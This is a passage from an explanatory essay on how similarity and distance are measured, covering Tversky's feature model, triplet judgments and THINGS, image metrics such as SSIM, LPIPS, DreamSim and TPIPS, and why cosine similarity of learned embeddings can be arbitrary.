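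But the region for "red" seems to depend on the object. Sileno and colleagues point out that the colour of a "red" dog is closer to what we usually call brown. They propose subtracting the typical colour of a dog from the colour of this dog and applying "red" to the difference. The same shade can then be red on a dog and brown on a book, so a single distance between shades isn't enough to decide which things are red.

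### Features, and comparisons with a direction

Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, argued that faces, countries and personalities are better described by features than by positions. If A and B are the feature sets of a and b, his contrast model gives the similarity of a to b as

S(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A).

The three terms cover the features that a and b share, those that only a has, and those that only b has. The function f measures how prominent a set of features is, and θ, α and β are weights. Tversky suggests that people focus on a when they judge how similar a is to b, and that α is therefore larger than β.

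Capital letters make a simple example. Count each straight stroke as one feature, so that F has three strokes and E has the same three plus one more. With θ = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2,

- S(F, E) = 3 − 0.8 × 0 − 0.2 × 1 = 2.8
- S(E, F) = 3 − 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 0 = 2.2

F is therefore more similar to E than E is to F. To test this prediction, Tversky and Yoav Cohen flashed pairs of letters for about a millisecond each and asked 32 people whether the two were identical. In each block of trials, participants knew one of the letters, the standard, in advance. They wrongly answered "same" 17.1% of the time when the standard contained the other letter, as E contains F, and 12.4% of the time when the other letter contained the standard.

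Judgments of countries showed the same pattern. Of 69 Israeli students, 66 preferred the statement "North Korea is similar to China" to "China is similar to North Korea". Other students rated 21 pairs of countries and gave higher similarity ratings when the less prominent country came first. No symmetric distance can reproduce this asymmetry, though Tversky accepts symmetry as a useful approximation in many contexts.

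Vectors can still produce asymmetry if each concept is a set of vectors. Kaushik and Thompson (2024), in *Modelling metric violations in (geometric) conceptual spaces*, had ChatGPT write 50 phrases about each country and turned every phrase into a vector with BERT, an older language model. To get the distance from X to Y, they find the nearest vector in Y for each vector in X, and take the largest of these distances. Suppose "dog" consists of the points 1 and 2 on a line, and "animal" of 1, 2 and 5. The distance from dog to animal is 0, but from animal to dog it is 3, because 5 is 3 away from its nearest neighbour. (The paper gives its own dog example the wrong way round.)

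The asymmetries from this measure correlated with those in ratings by about 200 people in the US. The results also depended on the wording of the request to ChatGPT, which in effect determined the respects in which countries were compared. Phrases about everything great about a country predicted the asymmetries better, while balanced descriptions predicted overall similarity better.

People don't treat similarity and difference as exact opposites either. Tversky asked one group which of two pairs of countries was more similar, and another group which was more different. Most people in both groups chose West and East Germany over Ceylon and Nepal, 67% as more similar and 70% as more different. He explains that people give shared features more weight when they judge similarity than when they judge difference, and that the two Germanies were well known, with many shared and many distinctive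 features. If so, a conversion such as d = 1 − s can't turn a good model of similarity into a good model of difference.

The contrast model has its own weakness because someone has to list the features. According to *On the similarity of features*, people already rely on similarity judgments to pick out features. For example, to say that two faces share a smile, a person must already have judged two different curves of the mouth to be alike.

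### Is the triangle inequality false of people?

Tversky also offers an example against the triangle inequality. Jamaica is similar to Cuba because both are in the Caribbean, and Cuba was similar to Russia because both were communist, but Jamaica and Russia have little in common. He admits that such examples don't necessarily refute the inequality, and Victor and colleagues showed that rankings of pairs alone can never refute it.

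Yearsley, Barque-Duran and colleagues (2017), in *The triangle inequality constraint in similarity judgments*, made the claim testable by adopting Shepard's law. If similarity is e^(−d), the triangle inequality becomes

s(A, C) ≥ s(A, B) × s(B, C).

They asked 431 people to rate the pairs in 40 triplets, such as razor, knife and fork, and report that people can violate this inequality. Whether ratings violate it depends on the curve assumed to relate similarity to distance. Suppose two pairs in a triplet have similarities of 0.8 and 0.7. Under the exponential law, the third pair's similarity must be at least 0.56. Under the curve e^(−d²), which some psychologists use for stimuli that are easy to confuse, the minimum is only 0.32. A rating of 0.4 would therefore violate the inequality only under the exponential law.

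Tversky and Gati (1982), in *Similarity, separability, and the triangle inequality*, give a better argument, because rescaling the distances doesn't get around it. They consider the triangle inequality together with segmental additivity, the requirement that distances add up along a straight line, as lengths do. Adding a constant to every distance can make the triangle inequality hold, but it breaks additivity. In experiments with house plants, parallelograms, schematic faces and histograms, people judged things that differed in two separable attributes to be more different than the two conditions together allow. So the distances between such things can't behave like ordinary lengths in a space.

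### Attention changes the weights

Defenders of geometric models reply that a person doesn't use the same distance for every comparison. Suppose region has weight w, politics has weight 1 − w, and any difference counts as 1. Jamaica and Cuba differ only in politics, so they are 1 − w apart. Cuba and Russia differ only in region, so they are w apart. Jamaica and Russia differ in both, so they are 1 apart whatever w is. With a fixed w, the two shorter distances add up to 1 and the triangle inequality holds. But if w is 0.9 when people compare Jamaica with Cuba and 0.1 when they compare Cuba with Russia, each of those distances is 0.1. Their sum is 0.2, which is less than the distance between Jamaica and Russia, so the triangle inequality fails.

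The psychologist Robert Nosofsky built attention weights of this kind into his influential model of how people categorise things. Yearsley and colleagues call the explanation post hoc unless something independent predicts the weights. That is fair, because weights that can change for every pair can fit almost any set of judgments.

Tversky does predict some of the changes. He proposes that a feature gains weight when it helps sort the things being compared into groups. In one experiment, people chose which of three countries was most similar to Austria. When the options were Sweden, Hungary and Poland, the most common choice was Sweden, but when Norway replaced Poland, it was Hungary.

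| Third option | Sweden | Hungary | Third option itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 49% | 36% | 15% |
| Norway | 14% | 60% | 26% |

When Poland was present, people tended to group Poland with Hungary and Austria with Sweden. When Norway was present instead, they grouped Norway with Sweden, which left Austria with Hungary. Tversky had used these groupings to predict the direction in which similarity judgments would change.

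The pair being compared also affects which features count. Tversky notes that "a man is like a tree" suggests that people have roots, while "a tree is like a man" suggests that trees have life histories. Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993), in *Respects for Similarity*, argue that the process of comparison helps determine the respects in which two things are similar. For example, "an atom is like the solar system" directs attention to one thing revolving around another, not to heat or color. Markman and Gentner (1993), in *Splitting the Differences*, propose that people compare two concepts by lining up their structures, which separates differences related to the shared structure from unrelated ones. A car and a motorcycle both have wheels, so a difference in the number of wheels is related to their shared structure.

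This partly answers Goodman's charge that the word "similar" is redundant. If people select respects in a regular way as they compare things, psychologists can study how they do it. But the selection also varies with the person and the setting. Medin and colleagues report that people found a snake and a raccoon much more similar when the context was pets. A judgment that a designer collects in one context may therefore not hold in another.

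### Fitting a distance to triplet judgments

Similarity ratings are hard to combine across people, because one person's 7 out of 10 may be another's 5. Many researchers therefore use triplet judgments, in which a person sees three items and picks the odd one out, in effect choosing the other two as the most similar pair. They then fit a distance to these choices.

1. Describe each item as a vector, using either recorded features or the embedding from a trained encoder.
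2. Compute a similarity s for each of the three pairs, for example minus the squared distance.
3. Convert the similarities into choice probabilities with a softmax, which raises e to the power of each similarity and divides by the total. The probability that a person picks k as the odd one out is e^(s_ij) / (e^(s_ij) + e^(s_ik) + e^(s_jk)).
4. Adjust the parameters to make the choices that people actually made more probable, and repeat over many triplets.

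In the simplest version, the parameters are the entries of a square matrix M, which defines the Mahalanobis distance:

d²(x, y) = (x − y)ᵀ M (x − y).

If only the diagonal entries of M are non-zero, they are attention weights, one for each feature. Off-diagonal entries allow for interactions, so that differences in two features together can count for more or less than the two differences separately. M must be positive semidefinite so that squared distances are never negative. Rahnama and Hüllermeier (2020) note in *Learning Tversky Similarity* that most work on distance learning adjusts weights of this sort.

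A more flexible approach adjusts the whole encoder. A retrained encoder can capture information that the original vectors left out. It also has far more parameters, so it needs more human judgments, or some other restraint, to avoid memorising the ones it is trained on. Variants of this approach produce the metrics that score image distortions.

The three coloured shapes from Goodman's problem form a triplet. Let the squared distance between two shapes be the weight on colour if their colours differ, plus the weight on shape if their shapes differ, with both weights starting at 1. Suppose a person picks the red circle as the odd one out. The usual measure of error is −ln P, where P is the predicted probability of that choice. One step of gradient descent on this error, with a step size of 1, lowers the weight on colour to 0.58 and raises the weight on shape to 1.58.

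| Odd one out | Most similar pair | Squared distance before | Probability before | Squared distance after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | the two squares | 1 | 42% | 0.58 | 64% |
| Green square | the two red shapes | 1 | 42% | 1.58 | 23% |
| Red square | green square and red circle | 2 | 16% | 2.16 | 13% |

One judgment has moved the prediction from 42% to 64%. If a second person picks the green square, the next step moves the weights back towards colour.

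Suppose half of a large crowd always groups by shape and the other half always groups by colour. The best fit gives the two features equal weight and predicts that each grouping is chosen about half the time. A crowd of unsure people who each pick one of the two at random would produce the same fit. The softmax models all variation as chance, so the fit doesn't distinguish people who disagree about what matters from people who are unsure.

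It also assumes that the similarity of two items doesn't depend on the third. If people choose which of three countries is most similar to Austria, then under a softmax with fixed similarities, the ratio of Sweden's share of the choices to Hungary's stays the same when the third option changes. In Tversky's data, the ratio was 49 to 36 when the third option was Poland and 14 to 60 when it was Norway. Averaging over many third items reduces this problem, but the fitted similarity then describes an average context.

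The form of the question limits what a distance fitted to the answers can capture. An odd-one-out choice has no direction, so it can't show that F is more similar to E than E is to F. Rahnama and Hüllermeier trained a model based on Tversky's and found that it did very well compared with Euclidean and cosine distances on two sets of images. But their training data counted two images as similar if they had the same class label, which made similarity symmetric, so they set α equal to β. Their result supports comparing images by semantic features such as "saddle" or "snow", but it doesn't test asymmetry.

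### From THINGS to aligned vision models

The largest collection of odd-one-out judgments comes from THINGS, a project that assembled photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. These objects form about 1.06 billion possible triplets. Hebart, Zheng and colleagues collected 1.46 million choices, about one for every 700 triplets, for *Revealing the multidimensional mental representations of natural objects underlying human similarity judgements* (2020). A later release, *THINGS-data* (2023), raised the total to 4.7 million.

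Hebart and colleagues gave each object its own list of numbers and fitted the lists directly to the choices, without starting from an encoder. They set the similarity of two objects equal to the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. No entry could be negative, and a penalty pushed most of them to zero. These restrictions make each position in the list, or dimension, easier to interpret, since it measures how much of something an object has. The 2020 data gave 49 dimensions and the larger set gave 66. The researchers could name most of them by looking at the highest-scoring objects. Some dimensions correspond to kinds of thing, such as food and animals, and others to appearance, such as colour and roundness.

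This is good evidence that people's choices share a structure that a modest number of respects can capture. The evidence covers single objects that can be photographed, so it may not extend to concepts such as justice or debt.

In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Nature, 2025), Muttenthaler and colleagues used the THINGS judgments to bring vision models closer to human judgments of similarity. They argue that people organise concepts in a hierarchy, from fine distinctions between breeds of dog to broad ones between living and man-made things, and that vision models capture only part of it. Millions of judgments are still a small dataset for retraining a large encoder, so they first adjusted one model, the teacher, to match the human choices. They then used the teacher to label a much larger number of new triplets and trained other vision models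 on those labels.

The retrained models agreed better with people on several similarity tasks, including new judgments at different levels of the hierarchy. They also did better on some ordinary machine-learning tasks, such as classifying images unlike those in their training data. These gains suggest that the human judgments contained useful information that the models hadn't learned in their original training. But most of the training signal came from the teacher, so any errors in how it extended human judgments to new images would pass to the other models.

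### Models as judges

If a model can imitate human judges, researchers may not need to collect human ratings. Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025) tested this with 360 photographs of rocks in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*. Vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, rated the similarity of all 64,620 pairs on a scale from 1 to 9. The researchers used multidimensional scaling to turn each model's ratings into an eight-dimensional space, and did the same with human ratings from earlier work.

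They then used each space to predict how people had sorted 120 of the rocks into 10 geological categories. They made the predictions with Nosofsky's model, which adds up a rock's similarity to the known examples of each category. In this model, similarity falls exponentially with distance, as in Shepard's law. The table gives the share of the variation in people's answers that each space explained, first alone and then with attention weights and five more dimensions that people had rated.

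| Source of the similarities | Eight dimensions | With attention weights and extra dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| People | 83.5% | 92.1% |
| GPT-4o | 89.5% | 92.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 86.0% | 91.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 75.7% | 89.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 74.4% | 89.4% |
| CLIP embeddings | 72.9% | 89.0% |
| ResNet-50, an image classifier | 55.0% | 84.0% |

Ratings from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, were a better basis for predicting people than people's own ratings were. Sanders and colleagues suggest that the model's ratings are a less noisy version of human ones. This is plausible, because most pairs had only one or two human ratings. But because the comparison used a sparse human sample and a complete set of model ratings, it doesn't show that GPT-4o would do better than an average of many human ratings per pair. Most of the gap disappears in the last column.

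GPT-4o's space matched the human one closely on lightness (a correlation of 0.93) but poorly on red versus green hue (0.32). With ten dimensions instead of eight, the correlation for hue rose to 0.80, so the model's ratings did contain the hue information, but less prominently. A high overall score can hide such a difference in weighting, so a designer who cares about hue would need to check it separately.

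Du and colleagues (2025), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, used models instead of people to judge the THINGS objects. They collected 4.7 million triplet judgments and recovered 66 dimensions, many of which they could interpret as dimensions people use. Using models makes it easier to obtain similarities for new objects. For a new kind of question, however, someone still has to collect enough human answers to check whether the model's answers agree with them.

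### Whose judgments

Tversky's participants were Israeli students aged 18 to 28 who judged countries during the Cold War. Marjieh and colleagues recruited people in the US through online platforms, as did Kaushik and Thompson. Such samples may be adequate for judging the lightness of rocks, but they are a weaker basis for judging the similarity of countries, because a change of government can alter the right answer.

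Even within one sample, people often choose differently when they see the same triplet. For THINGS, Hebart and colleagues estimated that this disagreement prevents any model from predicting more than about two thirds of individual choices, compared with one third for guessing. Their model came close to that limit.

Medin and colleagues describe agreement between raters as fairly good, though perhaps lower than one might expect. They also caution that experimenters tend to notice the same features as their participants, and to choose experiments in which those features vary. The agreement may therefore reflect shared habits of attention, and it could fall when the items differ in ways that matter to only some people.

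Some disagreements about similarity are systematic. Medin and colleagues cite a study in which physics novices grouped problems by surface features and experts grouped them by underlying principles. They also report that five-year-olds say a cloud is like a sponge because both are round and fluffy, while adults say both hold water and give it back. In these cases one group knows more, so a designer has a reason to prefer its judgments, at least for teaching physics.

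In *Is It Culture or Is It Language?*, Ji, Zhang and Nisbett (2004) asked Chinese and European American students which two of three things went together most closely. Given a monkey, a panda and a banana, for example, a student could pair the two animals or pair the monkey with the banana it eats. The Chinese students relied more on relationships such as eating, while the European American students relied more on shared categories. Neither answer is a mistake, but a distance fitted to the pooled choices would average over the difference. A designer can preserve the difference by fitting separate weights for each group, but then has to decide which group's distance the system will use.

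## Distances between images

For decades, image software compared pictures pixel by pixel, without any model of human judgment. Later metrics compared features that match human perception better, and then fitted those features to people's votes. Each step improved agreement with people, but also depended on which question they were chosen to answer.

### Pixel error

The simplest distance between two images of the same size is the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared differences between matching pixels. In a greyscale image with brightness values from 0 to 255, adding 10 to every pixel gives an MSE of 100. Adding 10 to a random half of the pixels and subtracting 10 from the rest also gives 100, because 10² and (−10)² are equal. But the first image looks slightly brighter than the original, and the second looks grainy.

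MSE ignores how the errors are arranged. Shuffling the pixels of both images in the same way would make both unrecognisable but leave the MSE between them unchanged. Small shifts can also produce large errors. If black and white stripes one pixel wide shift by one pixel, every pixel changes by 255, the largest error possible, although the pattern looks the same.

### SSIM

Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, proposed the structural similarity index (SSIM). They assume that human vision is adapted to pick out the structure of a scene, which doesn't depend on the lighting. SSIM therefore compares small windows of the two images in three respects: average brightness, contrast, and the pattern that remains after removing both. In its usual form, the index for one window is

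SSIM(x, y) = (2μ_x μ_y + C₁)(2σ_xy + C₂) / ((μ_x² + μ_y² + C₁)(σ_x² + σ_y² + C₂)).

Here μ is the average brightness, σ² the variance, and σ_xy the covariance, which is high when the two windows get lighter and darker in the same places. C₁ and C₂ are small constants, usually 6.5 and 58.5, that prevent division by numbers near zero. The score for the whole image is the average over all windows.

SSIM gives different scores to two changes that MSE treats as equal. In a window with an average brightness of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, adding 10 to every pixel gives an SSIM of 0.995. Random changes of ±10 leave the average at about 100 but raise the variance from 400 to 500, which gives 0.90. In a smoother window, with a standard deviation of 5, the same random changes give 0.52. This fits the common observation that grain is more visible in a clear sky than in gravel.

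Wang, Bovik and colleagues illustrate the difference between MSE and SSIM with a photograph of a boat, altered in five ways that all give an MSE of 210. SSIM is 0.99 for a uniform change in brightness, 0.92 for stretched contrast, 0.77 for scattered black and white specks, 0.71 for blur and 0.69 for JPEG compression. They argue that a simple formula can almost undo the changes in brightness and contrast, whereas blur and compression destroy detail permanently.

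"Image Quality Assessment: From Error Visibility to Structural Similarity" compares SSIM with people's ratings of the quality of 344 compressed images. Quality differs from similarity, since a change can be obvious without being objectionable. The paper also notes that the same viewer will score an image differently when given different instructions.

### LPIPS

SSIM still compares pixels at matching positions, so a slight shift or warp can lower the score sharply. A network that recognises objects has to cope with such changes, which makes its internal activations a promising basis for a distance. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, built a metric on this idea called Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS). It has four steps:

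1. Pass both image patches through a trained network, such as the early image classifier AlexNet. At each of five layers, the network produces a list of activations for every position.
2. Scale each list to length 1, so that only the pattern of activations counts and not its overall strength.
3. At each position, subtract one list from the other, multiply each entry by a weight, square the results and add them up.
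4. Average over the positions in each layer, and add the averages for all layers.

In symbols,

d(x, x₀) = Σ_l (1 / H_l W_l) Σ_h,w ‖w_l ⊙ (ŷ_l,hw − ŷ⁰_l,hw)‖²,

where ŷ and ŷ⁰ are the scaled activations of the two patches, H_l and W_l are the height and width of layer l, and ⊙ multiplies the lists entry by entry. If every weight is 1, this amounts to cosine distance. Otherwise, the weights come from human judgments. AlexNet needs 1,152 of them, and none can be negative, because a difference in some feature shouldn't bring two patches closer. Fitting set about half of the weights to zero.

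Zhang and colleagues showed people a 64×64-pixel image patch with two distorted versions and asked which version was closer to the original. The distortions included noise, blur, colour shifts and warping. In a second test, people saw two patches for one second each and said whether they were the same. The second test has a correct answer, while answers to the first can depend on which respect people choose to compare. Methods that did well on one test usually did well on the other (a correlation of 0.93).

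Zhang and colleagues ask whether a red circle is more similar to a red square or to a blue circle. They used small patches partly to avoid such questions. LPIPS therefore suits comparisons in which people have few ways to judge similarity, and it doesn't settle how to weigh competing ones, such as color and shape.

The table gives the percentage of individual votes that each method matched in 2018, where guessing would match 50%. The real algorithms are programs that sharpen, colour or interpolate images.

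| Method | Artificial distortions | Real algorithms | All test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel error | 68.9 | 60.3 | 63.2 |
| SSIM | 69.7 | 59.8 | 63.1 |
| Untrained network | 70.6 | 61.1 | 64.3 |
| AlexNet, all weights equal | 76.8 | 65.0 | 68.9 |
| LPIPS (AlexNet, fitted weights) | 78.7 | 65.3 | 69.8 |
| People, as reported | 82.6 | 69.5 | 73.9 |

Most of LPIPS's gain over SSIM came from using a trained network, and fitting the weights added only about one point. SSIM did no better than pixel error, but many of the distortions moved or bent parts of the patch, which SSIM was not designed to handle.

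A metric can score higher than the figure reported for people. Suppose four of five raters choose one patch and the fifth chooses the other. A metric that picks the majority's patch matches 80% of the votes. The reported human figure for this case would be 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%, the chance that two randomly drawn votes agree. But this calculation can draw the same vote twice. Only six of the ten pairs of different raters agree, or 60%. The same correction reduces the overall human figure from 73.9% to about 67%. Compared with that corrected figure, LPIPS predicted a rater's choice slightly better than another rater would have.

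### DreamSim

Small patches can't show whether two photographs have the same layout or whether two dogs are in the same pose. Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023) therefore collected judgments of whole images for *DreamSim*. They used an image generator to make sets of three pictures of the same kind of thing. The pictures in each set varied in pose, viewpoint, shape, colour and number of items. Raters saw one picture as a reference and chose which of the other two was more similar to it.

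The researchers started with 100,000 triplets and kept about 20,000 on which at least six raters all agreed. In a separate check, other raters saw pairs of images for half a second each and said whether the two images were the same.

DreamSim joins an image's embeddings from three encoders (DINO, CLIP and an open-source version of CLIP) and compares two images by the cosine distance between their joined embeddings. Training adjusted less than 1% of the encoders' parameters so that, of two images, the one people judged more similar to a reference image would also be closer to it by this distance. The metric then agreed with people on 96.2% of the test triplets, compared with 90.8% for the three encoders without this training.

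This score isn't comparable with LPIPS's 69.8%, because DreamSim's test contains only triplets on which all raters agreed. Requiring unanimity makes sense if the goal is to model a quick reaction that everybody shares, but it probably removed many triplets in which people judged similarity in different respects, which are the hardest cases for a single distance.

Training on these judgments also improved agreement with the votes on LPIPS's patches but reduced agreement with the odd-one-out choices from THINGS, which concern kinds of object. Fu and colleagues suggest that people go by appearance more than category when they judge quickly.

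### TPIPS and named aspects

By contrast, Wang, Nitzan and colleagues (2026), in *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*, deliberately created image triplets in which different aspects of similarity conflict, and told raters which aspect to judge. Their metric, Text-Prompted Image Perceptual Similarity (TPIPS), was new in July 2026. It takes two images and a short phrase, such as "lighting" or "cat pose", and returns how similar the images are in that aspect.

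One of their examples describes three pictures of a golden retriever in a park:

| Aspect | Picture 1 | Picture 2 | Picture 3 | Odd one out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog pose | lying | sitting | sitting | Picture 1 |
| Lighting | sunny | overcast | sunny | Picture 2 |
| Trees | green | green | orange | Picture 3 |

Without a named aspect, there is little reason to prefer any of the three answers. To build a large collection of such cases, the researchers followed these steps:

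1. A language model rewrote a caption in three versions and listed the aspects it had varied, usually five to seven.
2. An image generator turned the three captions into pictures.
3. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, examined the pictures, removed aspects that didn't visibly vary and added others that did.
4. Five people assigned each aspect to the picture that differed most in that respect, or chose "can't tell". They also chose the odd one out overall.

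If at least three of the five people chose "can't tell", the researchers removed the aspect from the test set. For training, they kept such aspects and discarded only the "can't tell" votes. The full dataset has 1,044,495 votes on 24,342 triplets, with an average of ten to eleven aspects per triplet, including "overall".

TPIPS adapts Qwen3-VL-Embedding, an open vision-language model with 8 billion parameters, and learns from the votes through the softmax triplet model. Its faster version takes one image at a time, with an instruction naming the aspect, and produces an embedding. The similarity is the cosine between two such embeddings. The same photograph therefore has one embedding for lighting and another for pose, and a search engine can store both in advance.

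In the more accurate version, the model processes the aspect and both images together, so it can compare parts of one image directly with parts of the other. It then produces one vector for each image and computes the cosine similarity between them. The design guarantees that the order of the images doesn't affect their similarity and that every image has a similarity of 1 with itself.

A third version compares activations at several layers, as LPIPS does, but computes the weights from the named aspect. Using the same weights for every aspect reduced its agreement with people from 63.8% to 59.8%.

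Wang, Nitzan and colleagues ran two tests. The first used new triplets of the same kind as in training. The second used outputs from 17 programs for tasks such as editing photographs and building 3D models. Each question in this second test was which of two outputs was closer to a reference in a named aspect. The table gives the percentage of votes that each method matched.

| Method | Odd one out (chance 33.3) | Closer to a reference (chance 50) |
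|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 46.2 | 69.5 |
| DreamSim | 50.5 | 72.9 |
| GPT-5.4, rating pairs | 55.5 | 73.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, rating pairs | 58.4 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding, before training | 58.3 | 73.5 |
| TPIPS, faster version | 64.1 | 77.9 |
| TPIPS, more accurate version | 64.7 | 79.3 |
| Human consensus, as reported | 67.5 | about 89 |

LPIPS and DreamSim give the same answer whichever aspect is named, so they were bound to do badly when the right answer depended on the aspect. In the second test, their disadvantage varied by task. For edited photographs, LPIPS matched 62.2% of votes and TPIPS 72.5%. For programs that draw a scene from a new viewpoint, both matched about 97%, presumably because one output was usually better in every respect, so naming the aspect made little difference.

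The comparison with GPT-5.4 and Gemini is less one-sided than it looks in the table, where the models rated two images at a time, as a distance function must. When they saw all three images at once, Gemini's score rose to 62.0% on the odd-one-out test, and GPT-5.4's rose to 77.9% on the other test, matching the faster version of TPIPS. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, which may do better.

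The human consensus figure of 67.5% again counts each vote as agreeing with itself. With just under five votes per aspect in the odd-one-out test, it corresponds to about 59% agreement between different raters, so people often disagree even when they know which aspect to judge. By this corrected figure, TPIPS predicts a rater's choice better than another rater does, although it may still fall well short of always picking the majority's choice.

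TPIPS can also measure overall similarity. It matched 67.3% of the votes on LPIPS's patches, compared with 68.4% for LPIPS, and 94.0% on DreamSim's triplets, compared with 96.2% for DreamSim. TPIPS was not trained on either dataset.

### What remains after naming the aspect

Naming the aspect largely removes the ambiguity about what to compare. For the coloured shapes discussed earlier, TPIPS could give one similarity for colour and another for shape, without anyone having to choose w before collecting judgments. Wang, Nitzan and colleagues show something similar with a video in which a camera circles a teacup. Overall similarity to the first frame mostly follows the camera angle. Similarity in the number of cups hardly changes, while similarity in handle position changes a lot.

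A user who needs a single decision still has to choose the aspects, weigh them and set a threshold. The researchers search for pictures with the subject of one painting and the brushwork of another by adding the two similarities, which gives them equal weight. In another search, they subtract 0.3 times the overall similarity to get more varied results.

The model also doesn't separate aspects perfectly. When the aspect was the number of objects and the reference showed two ducks, TPIPS gave higher scores to other pairs of ducks than to pairs of other things. Because AI models proposed the aspects, the dataset may leave out differences those models miss. The researchers add that their raters don't represent all viewers.

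### How learned image metrics fail

A learned metric can improve on the kinds of change in its training data while getting worse on others. Zhang and colleagues retrained all of AlexNet on the votes they had collected, instead of fitting only the weights. Agreement rose from 78.7% to 80.6% on artificial distortions, but fell from 65.3% to 64.3% on the outputs of real algorithms. The retrained network's score on those outputs was also lower than the 65.0% from AlexNet with no fitting.

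A metric that matches general impressions of similarity may also do poorly on a more specific question. *Are These the Same Apple?* (2023) tested whether metrics could identify photographs of the same object. DreamSim performed about as well as CLIP, which did worse than the paper's own metric in every category except changes of pose. Cropping out the background helped both DreamSim and CLIP in every category but pose, which suggests that the background had been distorting the comparison.

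Switching to a network that classifies images more accurately doesn't reliably give better distances. Zhang and colleagues found that better classifiers tended to give better distances, but Fu and colleagues cite later work in which this pattern eventually stops holding. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of network with different mixtures of two goals, classifying images and modelling what images generally look like. On six comparisons with people, including one that used LPIPS's patches, the most human-like networks were trained for both. Training for classification alone may therefore make a network match human perception less well, though this experiment covered only one family of models.

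The agreement scores are also weak evidence of how the metric performs on images that someone has optimised against it. Chang Ortega and colleagues note that patterns too faint for people to see can fool standard image classifiers, and LPIPS takes its activations from such classifiers. An attacker may therefore be able to find an invisible change that greatly increases the distance, or an obvious change that barely affects it.

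The same problem can arise without an attacker. Wang, Nitzan and colleagues suggest using TPIPS as feedback for training image generators. A generator trained this way would learn to produce whatever scores well, including images that people wouldn't consider similar to the target. The votes behind TPIPS's 64.7% don't cover such images, so anyone using TPIPS for training would need new human judgments of the generator's output.

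*LipSim* (2023) proposes a provably robust perceptual metric. A common way to guarantee robustness is to limit how much the distance can change when the pixels change by a given amount. Suppose the distance can change by no more than the Euclidean size of the pixel change, and that image A is 0.3 from a reference and image B is 0.5 from it. An alteration to B must then be larger than 0.2 to bring B closer to the reference than A is.

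But this guarantee measures the alteration by pixel error, which the perceptual metric was meant to replace. Adding 10 to every pixel brightens an image slightly, while adding ±10 at random makes it grainy, yet both changes have the same Euclidean size. A guarantee too weak to cover the grain therefore doesn't cover the brightening either.

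## Distances between words, sentences and concepts inside a model

Language models also turn words and sentences into embedding vectors. Developers usually compare these by cosine similarity, taking a small angle between two embeddings to mean that the texts have similar meanings. Training supports this reading for some encoders. FaceNet's training adjusted the distances between embeddings directly, and many text encoders learn in a similar way from pairs of matching sentences. But many embeddings come from models trained for other tasks, such as predicting the next word or what a customer will watch. This training never compares two words or two films with each other, so it may not determine the angle between their embeddings.

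### The same predictions with different cosines

*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) demonstrates the problem for models that recommend films. Such a model has a vector for each user and each film. It predicts how much a user will like a film by taking the dot product of their vectors, which means multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results.

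Suppose two films have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), and two users have (2, 1) and (2, −1). The first user's predicted scores for the films are 2 + 1 = 3 and 2 − 1 = 1, and the second user's are 1 and 3. The film vectors are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. If we multiply the first entry of each film vector by 3 and divide the first entry of each user vector by 3, the changes cancel in every dot product, so the predictions stay the same. But the film vectors become (3, 1) and (3, −1), and their cosine rises to (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8.

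| | Films | Users | Predicted scores | Cosine between the films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 1) and (1, −1) | (2, 1) and (2, −1) | 3, 1 and 1, 3 | 0 |
| First axis of the films × 3 | (3, 1) and (3, −1) | (2/3, 1) and (2/3, −1) | 3, 1 and 1, 3 | 0.8 |
| Second axis of the films × 3 | (1, 3) and (1, −3) | (2, 1/3) and (2, −1/3) | 3, 1 and 1, 3 | −0.8 |

In general, let the rows of P be the user vectors and the rows of Q the film vectors, so that PQᵀ contains all the predictions. For any diagonal matrix D without zeros on its diagonal,

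(PD)(QD⁻¹)ᵀ = P D D⁻¹ Qᵀ = PQᵀ.

The dot products between films, however, change from QQᵀ to QD⁻²Qᵀ. Scaling each film vector to length 1 afterwards doesn't undo this, because D stretches some dimensions more than others. Steck and colleagues find that when the vectors have as many dimensions as there are films, one choice of D gives every pair of different films a cosine of zero, so each film is similar only to itself.

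### Which training removes the freedom

Training usually includes a penalty on large numbers, and the form of this penalty determines whether D remains free. Steck and colleagues compare two common objectives:

- Penalty on the product: ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖²
- Separate penalties: ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²)

X records which user watched which film, the rows of XA are the user vectors, the rows of B are the film vectors, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The product penalty depends only on ABᵀ, so it is the same for every row of the table. The separate penalties differ, because the squared entries of the user and film vectors add up to 14 in the original version, 22.9 with the first axis stretched and 28.2 with the second axis stretched. The lowest total that keeps these predictions is 12, when the film vectors are (√2, 1) and (√2, −1) and the users have the same two vectors. The cosine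 between the films is then 1/3. Rotating all the vectors together gives other solutions with the same total, but doesn't change the angles between them.

Separate penalties therefore give the cosine a unique value, but that value may not be meaningful. The 1/3 comes from a preference for small numbers, not from what the films are about. Steck and colleagues leave open whether the unique solution gives the best semantic similarities. They also cite experiments in which the product penalty predicted new data better, so a developer can have a good reason to choose it even though it leaves the cosines undetermined.

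Their proof covers only linear models like this one, but they expect deep networks to have similar or larger problems because different layers may have different penalties. They illustrate the linear result with simulated data on 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters, where three reasonable rescalings gave very different patterns of similarity. They simulated the data because they knew of no good measure of semantic similarity to check real embeddings against. In practice, a training run ends at one solution, so a developer sees one cosine for each pair of items and no sign that equally good solutions could give different values.

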